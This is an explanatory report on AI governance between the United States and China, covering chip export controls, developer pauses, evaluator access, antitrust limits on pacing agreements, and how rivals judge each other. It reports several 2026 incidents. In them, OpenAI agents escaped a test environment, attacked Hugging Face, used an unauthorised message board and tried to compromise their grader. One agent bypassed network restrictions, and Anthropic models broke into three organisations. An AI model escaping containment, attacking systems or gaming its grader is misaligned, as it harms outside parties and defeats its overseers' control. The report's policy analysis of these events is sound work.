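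None of these statements rules out a joint cap on training, but China has economic reasons to resist one because its government wants AI used throughout the economy. A plan from August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Developers could do much of this with models no larger than today's, so a cap on the largest training runs would not necessarily prevent China from meeting these targets. A ban on most new training, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would be a more serious obstacle.

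China's exclusion from the best chips is probably the harder problem. If both countries accepted the same cap on compute while the American chip controls stayed in place, China would still be unable to buy those chips, and American developers could expand faster when the cap ended. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to demand a change in the controls before accepting a cap, even if they feared advanced AI as much as the Americans did.

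### Who signed at the summits and the UN

Larger meetings fit this pattern. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused, saying the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

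A year later, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary, non-binding declaration at a summit in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. That month, both governments declined to sign another non-binding declaration, on military AI, at a meeting in A Coruña, Spain. Its principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, which makes the missing text from Shenzhen more noticeable.

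The UN General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint a scientific panel on AI to inform a new annual dialogue among governments. The panel can publish assessments but cannot limit research. China voted in favour. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat said the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

American officials have opposed even a weak UN body while accepting direct talks with China, so they object partly to who would make the rules. None of the texts China signed would have restricted its developers or let inspectors into its data centres, so its readiness to sign them is little evidence of whether it would accept limits.

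### Chip controls as leverage and as an obstacle

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can now buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. Many of them had been using better chips by renting time on them in data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on such remote access. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that China called this "economic coercion".

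In principle, the United States could use these controls as leverage by offering more chips in return for declared training runs or inspections. China also has leverage, because it supplies minerals that American chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, which was widely seen as retaliation for new American chip restrictions. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Other controls remain, including a ban on exports for American military use.

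So far the two governments have used this leverage mainly against each other's trade restrictions. Because the September talks excluded chip controls, Bessent could not offer to ease them in exchange for AI limits. Excluding them made the incident channel easier to agree on, but it also removed the American concession that China wants most.

A trade of chips for limits would also face a commitment problem. If the United States sold China 100,000 H200s, China could expel the inspectors once the chips had arrived. By the earlier estimate, those chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The United States could stop further sales but could not recover the chips. If China instead opened its data centres first, a later American government could restore export controls after the inspectors had finished.

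Selling the chips in small batches would reduce the risk for both sides. Renting would reduce it further for the United States, since the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once. A data centre in a third country might also be easier for both sides to inspect than one in China. Chinese developers would have to accept that the host could monitor how they used the chips and cut off their access in a dispute. The November rules make such a deal harder, though American negotiators could use them as a bargaining tool by offering to relax them for monitored data centres.

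Export controls can also weaken verification over time. If China builds its own supply chain, inspectors can no longer count its new chips at a few foreign factories and will need access to Chinese ones. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips, although he thinks they are probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, permission to buy H200s is already a weak concession.

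American negotiators may also be unable to deliver what they offer. The Treasury leads the AI talks, but the Commerce Department issues the chip rules. Bessent had to play down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after a dispute involving Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Chinese officials blame such divisions for the latest restrictions and so rely on Xi's relationship with Trump to slow the restrictions. An agreement meant to last years would be weak if it depended on one president's goodwill.

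China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rules but still extended the minerals suspension. Relations then worsened. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, and on 30 November it warned American companies about growing risks there. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, a few weeks before the trade truce expires. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may stop too, because the same officials run both. The two governments could make the incident channel less vulnerable by giving it its own technical staff before the truce expires.

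## Why do AI developers hesitate to pause or bind one another?

The companies that train frontier AI could slow down without waiting for a treaty. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new AI company, xAI, a few months later.

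Companies instead made conditional promises, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes. If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would first have to make sure customers could not easily get that help. Companies that disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does.

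By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, had said they would write one. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge to test their models for risks, though it did not commit them to a pause.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

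Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and has loosened it since. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without first writing the detailed tests that the 2023 policy required to warn of the next level of danger. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that requirement.

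*Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, removed the requirement to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control. The new version also replaced firm commitments with public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on. The company said that competitors had not adopted similar limits, as it had hoped they would, and that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

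According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception could cover most situations, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### From pausing to pacing

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

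He uses "pacing" to mean that developers keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Finally, the governments of those countries seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

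Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not reduce the danger from models that escape during testing.

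Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers will not buy dangerous products. That incentive is weaker when the victims are not customers. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during an internal test, before anyone could buy the model involved.

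No leading Chinese developer is known to have responded to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global rule-making. Amodei does want to combine the slowdown with tighter limits on China's access to chips, which gives Chinese developers little reason to join.

### The pauses of 2026

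By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their own work after accidents. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the most serious one. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that graded their test.

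OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

A second OpenAI pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead links it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

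Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a several-week halt to some testing and training. In November, Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model, this time without an accident prompting the decision.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Duration | Condition for restarting |
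|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning before release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's own judgement |
| OpenAI, September | An agent evaded network restrictions | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No fixed end | OpenAI is confident that it has added enough safeguards |
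| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins at three organisations | External cyber tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | The first stage of training its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |

The companies could act quickly because they didn't need anyone's consent. But each decided for itself which work to stop and when it was safe to resume, and its competitors were free to keep training. An agreed pause would have to settle these points in advance, including what happens if one company thinks the problem is solved and another does not.

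Anthropic's November delay gives some idea of how much of its lead a developer loses by slowing down. Amodei estimates that American models are usually six to twelve months ahead of major Chinese ones, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that lead, but almost half of a three-month lead over another American company. A developer that slows down alone therefore risks falling behind a domestic competitor well before a Chinese one catches up.

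A week's delay also means more lost progress than it used to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

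But Anthropic continued some of its work during the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft. This work also protects Anthropic's business, which may offset part of the delay's cost.

### What developers say they fear

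Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it would accept stricter limits if its competitors had to accept them too. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days on its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). One would expect this from a company that fears falling behind, but it is weak evidence because a company risks little by supporting a strict law if Congress is unlikely to pass it.

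Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own listing. Both want valuations of around a trillion dollars or more, which investors will pay only if they expect rapid growth. Holland & Knight warn that a pacing agreement could raise questions about directors' duties to shareholders. Those duties should constrain Anthropic less than an ordinary company, because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit.

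So far, investors have not punished restraint. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading cannot show that the delay caused the rise, and investors might react differently if a pause lasted a year or if a competitor released a better model during it.

Critics doubt that Anthropic would stop even if everyone else did. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the first objection no longer applies if the pause includes China. He asks whether Amodei would then support an indefinite pause, and presumes he would not. If that is right, better inspections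 would not persuade Anthropic to accept a full pause, though they might help it agree to a slower pace.

Anthropic's record supports both readings. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list by the critic Nathan Calvin that includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. A company that believes it must lead to make AI safe can make many such sacrifices and still refuse any limit that might make it lose the lead.

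### Can outside evaluators keep a company honest?

Companies that agreed to slow down would also need to know whether the others were keeping their word. Embedded evaluators could tell them without revealing a competitor's technology. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is an early example of the measurements an agreement on pace would need.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined passages. METR may publicly dispute a removal if it does not reveal what the passage said.

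Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. Those with the lowest level of access investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing part of a company risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of removals as METR.

Trade secrets made these terms hard to negotiate. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks, had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. But the details a company most wants to hide may be the ones that show whether a model is dangerous. Companies face the same trade-off between transparency and security as states do, but with commercial competitors instead of foreign armies.

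In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. They would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, but a large bank has whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow established procedures. The companies also choose their own evaluators, who therefore have a reason to avoid upsetting them.

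Without evaluators, outsiders must rely mainly on what companies write about themselves. thezvi thinks Meta or xAI could easily produce a risk report that technically met a legal requirement but revealed little, and that Anthropic could do the same. Evaluators who could see training records would make this harder, but only at companies that gave them access.

### What competition law allows

Competitors that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that pauses on its own makes no such agreement, so Section 1 did not bar the 2026 pauses.

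American courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, such as a plain deal between competitors to produce less. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. John Bergmayer, a lawyer quoted in Clubic, thinks the developers made their legal position worse by asking for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and presented later releases as a consequence.

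This distinction matters because of the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. Suppose several developers designed a test for dangerous hacking skills and agreed not to release any model that failed it. They could argue that the test would be pointless without the restriction. An agreement not to train larger models next year would be harder to defend, because the restriction would be the whole project. David Lawrence, a former official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes the doctrine protects agreements that prevent catastrophes.

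| What American developers might do together | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Share technical information about attacks and software flaws | Usually allowed |
| Design common safety tests | Easier to defend if the project is narrow and each company makes its own business decisions |
| Hold back models that fail a common test | Disputed |
| Slow or cap all frontier training | High risk without new legislation |

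In its clearest guidance, a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the government said that companies could usually share technical information about threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this is a useful model for safety work but does not necessarily cover agreements on development speed or release timing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives some joint research projects partial protection from antitrust claims.

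The government also withdrew its broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, reports that officials asked in February 2026 for comments on a replacement but had not issued one when the article appeared. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an antitrust investigation may discourage even cooperation that clearly benefits the public.

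Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two positions are compatible because those talks apparently covered cooperation on safety but not a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies later sought a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

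Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, since together these could shut out new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Their concern is reasonable because if the leading developers could jointly decide how fast anyone may advance, they could call a rule that protects their profits a safety measure.

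Other officials think companies can cooperate on safety under existing law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan before they carry it out, so developers that say antitrust law is stopping them could test that claim by submitting one. If the department objected, Congress would at least know which part of the plan needed an exemption.

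Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption that would let companies share information about AI systems that escape control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. By September the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. As described, it would not let companies agree to slow down together, and no exemption allowing that is known to have passed by early December.

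The European Union's competition rules raise the same problem more directly. Article 101 of its founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". An agreement can still be lawful if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Companies must normally judge for themselves whether an agreement meets these conditions, and risk a fine if the European Commission disagrees. No European exemption for an AI slowdown is known.

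In a European case, carmakers that had worked together on technology to reduce emissions were fined for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. Clubic puts the fine at about a billion dollars. The law professor Roger Alford warns that AI developers could face a similar accusation in the United States if they agreed not to adopt certain safety measures. A common AI standard should therefore set a minimum and leave every company free to do more.

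### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each signatory to the accord promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The accord does not limit the speed of development or require a company to stop training. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up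 the accord's message to the companies: press ahead and "police yourselves".

Nobody outside the companies has authority over these checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a testing method. Two companies could therefore hire auditors with very different access and standards, and both say they had complied. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might reduce these differences.

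Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. If an auditor finds a fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. A company that lied about its compliance might face a lawsuit under consumer or investor protection law, but one that openly withdrew would probably suffer only bad publicity.

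Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that if even one company withdrew from its voluntary commitments, the public would be in danger. His proposed law would require risk assessments before companies train frontier models or use them internally, as well as testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. Regulators could block a model if its abilities passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. The law would bind competitors that never signed the accord, and companies could comply without agreeing among themselves to slow down. But it would apply only to developers within American jurisdiction, and Amodei relies on export controls to keep Chinese developers behind.

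## What happens when a rival is called reckless or unpredictable?

Amodei distrusts authoritarian governments with advanced AI, and Chinese officials suspect that American chip controls are meant to hold their country back. Such distrust affects what negotiators dare to offer and whether they believe the reply.

A hostile description usually mixes three claims, and each has different implications for talks.

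| Claim | What it predicts | What an agreement would need |
|---|---|---|
| The rival acts in bad faith | It will sign only to gain an advantage, and cheat if it can | Checks that do not depend on the rival's honesty |
| The rival is unpredictable | It may mean what it says today and change its mind next year | Short terms, advance notice and steps that the other side can reverse |
| The rival is reckless | It will accept dangers that most governments would avoid | Shared evidence about the dangers, and limits on the riskiest work |

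A government can deserve one of these labels without the others. The tariff plan the United States announced six days after the Shenzhen summit suggests that American policy can change quickly, but it does not show that American officials lied in Shenzhen or that American developers are careless.

Unpredictability mainly limits how long an agreement can last. If a government has a 10 percent chance of abandoning an agreement each year, a five-year agreement has a 59 percent chance of lasting its full term. If the yearly chance of abandonment is 30 percent, the agreement's chance of lasting five years falls to 17 percent.

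A rival's recklessness can strengthen the case for talks. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, a race between both countries carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and is worth 1.0 to each. If a careless rival raises that risk to 60 percent, the race is worth only 0.4. Replacing the race with mutual restraint would then gain a careful country 2.1 instead of 1.5, so it should be willing to give up more for inspections. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

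The rival has to see the danger too before it will agree to limits. If it is careless because it thinks racing is safe, it may be in deadlock and refuse any limit. Negotiators would then do better to start with evidence about accidents than with a draft treaty.

### What officials and developers have said about their rivals

In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and recommended restrictions on Chinese models. Two months later Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing on how to win the AI race. He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

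*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes Cruz, argues that US officials and companies use talk of a race to resist domestic rules. It adds that the same talk reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". Talk of a race does not always succeed, however. Cruz had championed a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025.

Later that month the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for global dominance. Three days after that, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. The two governments had still not held a second round of AI talks by the end of the year.

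The language was no gentler in 2026, but it did not prevent the incident channel or the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. According to The Straits Times, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview in which he reported the understanding. He said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

This record cannot show what effect the words themselves had. Governments that distrust each other more probably also speak more harshly, so distrust can cause both the harsh language and the failed talks.

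Words are most likely to matter when both countries would hold back if they trusted each other. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. A country that is 70 percent sure holds back, but if speeches about a race reduce its confidence to 60 percent, it races. Its rival then sees a real race and has good reason to join. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if the idea of an AI race takes hold.

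During the Cold War, Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. According to the historian John Lewis Gaddis, Reagan later said that he had chosen the phrase "with malice aforethought" and that he thought it had worked (reproduced in *John Lewis Gaddis on Reagan and Gorbachev*, International School History).

At first, relations got worse. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* describes how the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, concluded that begging the "imperialists" for peace would not work. The Soviet Union broke off arms control talks when American missiles arrived in Western Europe in late 1983, and a year later it planned a 45 percent increase in military spending. The missiles explain the walkout better than the speech does. Reagan signed a treaty eliminating those missiles four years after the walkout, so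 the insult had not made an agreement impossible.

### Why a friendly offer may change nothing

Reagan and his advisers eventually took Soviet offers seriously, but John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, rarely did. The political scientist Ole Holsti studied hundreds of Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union in *The Belief System and National Images* (1962). Holsti coded how hostile, strong and successful Dulles thought the Soviet Union was at each point, and how good or bad he thought it was overall.

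How hostile Dulles thought the Soviet Union was varied with events, but his overall judgment of it stayed almost entirely negative. When Soviet behaviour became friendlier, he tended to attribute the change to weakness or failure. In 1956, for example, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic pressure and worried that the men would go to work on nuclear weapons. Holsti called this an "inherent bad faith" model, because even concessions could not count as evidence of good intentions.

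The study covers only one man, and a secretary of state may sound more suspicious in public than he is in private. Dulles may also have been partly right about the economic pressure, but a country can make a concession for economic reasons and still want the agreement that follows.

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how an offer to negotiate should change an observer's view of a rival. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival sincerely wants restraint. Sincere rivals offer to negotiate 90 percent of the time, and insincere ones 30 percent. Out of 100 such rivals, 18 of the 20 sincere ones and 24 of the 80 insincere ones would make an offer. An offer therefore raises the chance that the rival is sincere to 18 out of 42, or about 43 percent. If no offer comes, the chance falls to 2 out of 58, or about 3 percent.

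| How the observer reads the evidence | Chance of sincerity before | After an offer | After no offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere rivals make offers more often | 20% | 43% | 3% |
| Both kinds make offers equally often | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An offer is a trick, but silence shows hostility | 20% | 20% | 3% |

An observer who thinks insincere rivals make offers as often as sincere ones has no reason to change their estimate of the rival's sincerity. This can be reasonable if the rival gives up nothing by making the offer, as with a vague proposal for a dialogue. The observer in the last row can only become more suspicious, whether or not the rival makes an offer. This is a logical mistake, because if silence is evidence against sincerity, an offer must be evidence for it.

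The rival may not realise it has failed to reassure anyone. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, quoted in *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, argue that leaders think their good intentions are obvious and so underestimate the need to prove them. The other side sees more hostility than there is and responds with hostility. For example, an American official who regards chip controls as purely defensive may see no need to explain what would make the United States lift them.

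### Does it matter who makes the proposal?

People can also reject a good offer because of who made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the best-known experiment, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. They told some people that the plan came from Reagan, others that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and the rest that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Surf Wiki's *Reactive devaluation* gives the results.

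| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan was even-handed or good for the United States |
|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

A gap of 46 percentage points between Reagan and Gorbachev would almost never arise by chance, even with only 30 people in each group. But pedestrians in one country are not a representative sample or trained negotiators.

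In 2002, Ifat Maoz and colleagues found the same tendency among Jewish Israelis, who thought less of a real Israeli peace plan when the researchers told them that Palestinians had written it.

Both experiments took place in bitter conflicts, so fear of the other side might have caused the effect. In *Testing the Hard Case*, Millard and Porter (2018) studied the nuclear agreement with Iran, a country their respondents did not consider very threatening. Respondents were still less willing to accept terms that came from the antagonist. How threatened they felt affected their overall willingness to accept a proposal, but neither threat nor trust significantly changed the effect of its source. This suggests that better relations between the United States and China might not eliminate the problem.

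Reactive devaluation may be only partly a bias. A pedestrian who knows little about missiles can reasonably suspect that Gorbachev would propose cuts that suited the Soviet Union. A government whose experts can study the terms has less excuse. To reduce the effect, rivals could ask a third country or a group of scientists to write the first draft of an AI agreement, so that neither side's politicians have to accept a text written by the other.

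In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one of the few experiments on how talk of an AI race affects opinion. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message, one about the risk that an arms race would lead to war, one about common humanity, or no message. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Most of the messages had little effect, but the one about war reduced support for military investment. This suggests that describing the race as dangerous can influence opinion more than describing it as a contest to win.

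That experiment is now eight years old, and it tested short messages on a public that had never used ChatGPT. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a newer and much larger survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. But the survey compares support for different military uses of AI and does not test how people respond to talk of a race. A more useful experiment would show American and Chinese participants the same draft agreement and change only how the text describes the other country.

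### Does it help to seem mad?

Some leaders have wanted their rivals to think them reckless. Richard Nixon hoped that North Vietnam would make peace if it believed he might do anything to end the war, an idea known as the madman theory. Gan's numbers show how this could work in an AI race. If a race between the two countries carries a 60 percent risk of catastrophe and the other risks stay the same, one country's payoffs are as follows.

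| Chicken | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country races | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Game theorists call this game chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves first. If a country is convinced that its rival will race whatever happens, its best choice is to hold back, which leaves the rival with a payoff of 3.2. Each country therefore has a reason to seem certain to race. But if both do this, they both race and each gets 0.4, the worst payoff in the table.

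In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), Roseanne McManus tested whether such a reputation helps leaders. She measured how far news coverage portrayed them as mad and compared this with their countries' disputes. Leaders with a reputation for madness were worse at deterring challenges in general. Once a crisis had begun, the reputation sometimes hurt them, and it helped only under certain conditions.

Coercion requires a promise as well as a threat, because a government will not give in to a madman unless it believes that he will then leave it alone. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), McManus compares Adolf Hitler, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. She argues that apparent madness is most useful when a leader seems to have extreme aims in one dispute but otherwise calculates normally, because opponents can then hope that a concession will satisfy him.

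Joshua Schwartz is somewhat more positive about the strategy. In five survey experiments reported in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), apparent madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign opponents, but it also reduced the leader's support at home, which could cancel out the benefit. Survey answers are weaker evidence than McManus's record of real disputes, although in a real dispute it is harder to separate the effect of a leader's reputation from other factors.

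These studies cover leaders who make threats. A safety agreement depends much more on promises, so a reputation for madness should be even less useful there. A government that seems willing to risk catastrophe might persuade its rival to slow down first, but would then struggle to convince anyone that it would slow down too. Its rival could respond with a secret programme or tighter export controls instead of restraint.

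### How political upheaval can make agreement possible

Uncertainty about a rival can also help negotiators. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that political upheaval inside one country makes arms control more likely. She uses "upheaval" to mean events that could change foreign policy, such as a new leader, a new cabinet or widespread protests.

Vaynman's theory concerns upheaval, such as a change of leader, rather than a leader who reverses himself every week. Upheaval matters because it weakens the other side's firm belief. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat sees no point in an agreement. The rival's new leader may or may not be less likely to cheat, but the doubt makes an agreement worth considering.

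In her theory, the effect of the upheaval depends on what the states thought of each other beforehand. States that expected each other to cooperate often rely on informal restraint, because monitoring costs money and reveals secrets. When they become less sure, they hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement before the upheaval. They now risk signing one, but only with intensive monitoring.

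An example based on Gan's prisoner's dilemma shows how both paths can follow from the same calculation. A country gets 2.5 if both sides keep their promises, 0.6 if it keeps its own but its rival cheats and isn't caught in time, and 1.0 if both race. A sincere rival complies and an insincere one cheats. Light monitoring lowers the country's payoff by 0.02 and catches 30 percent of cheating in time, while intensive monitoring lowers it by 0.14 and catches 90 percent. These monitoring figures are invented. The best option in each row is in bold.

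| Chance that the rival is sincere | No deal | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
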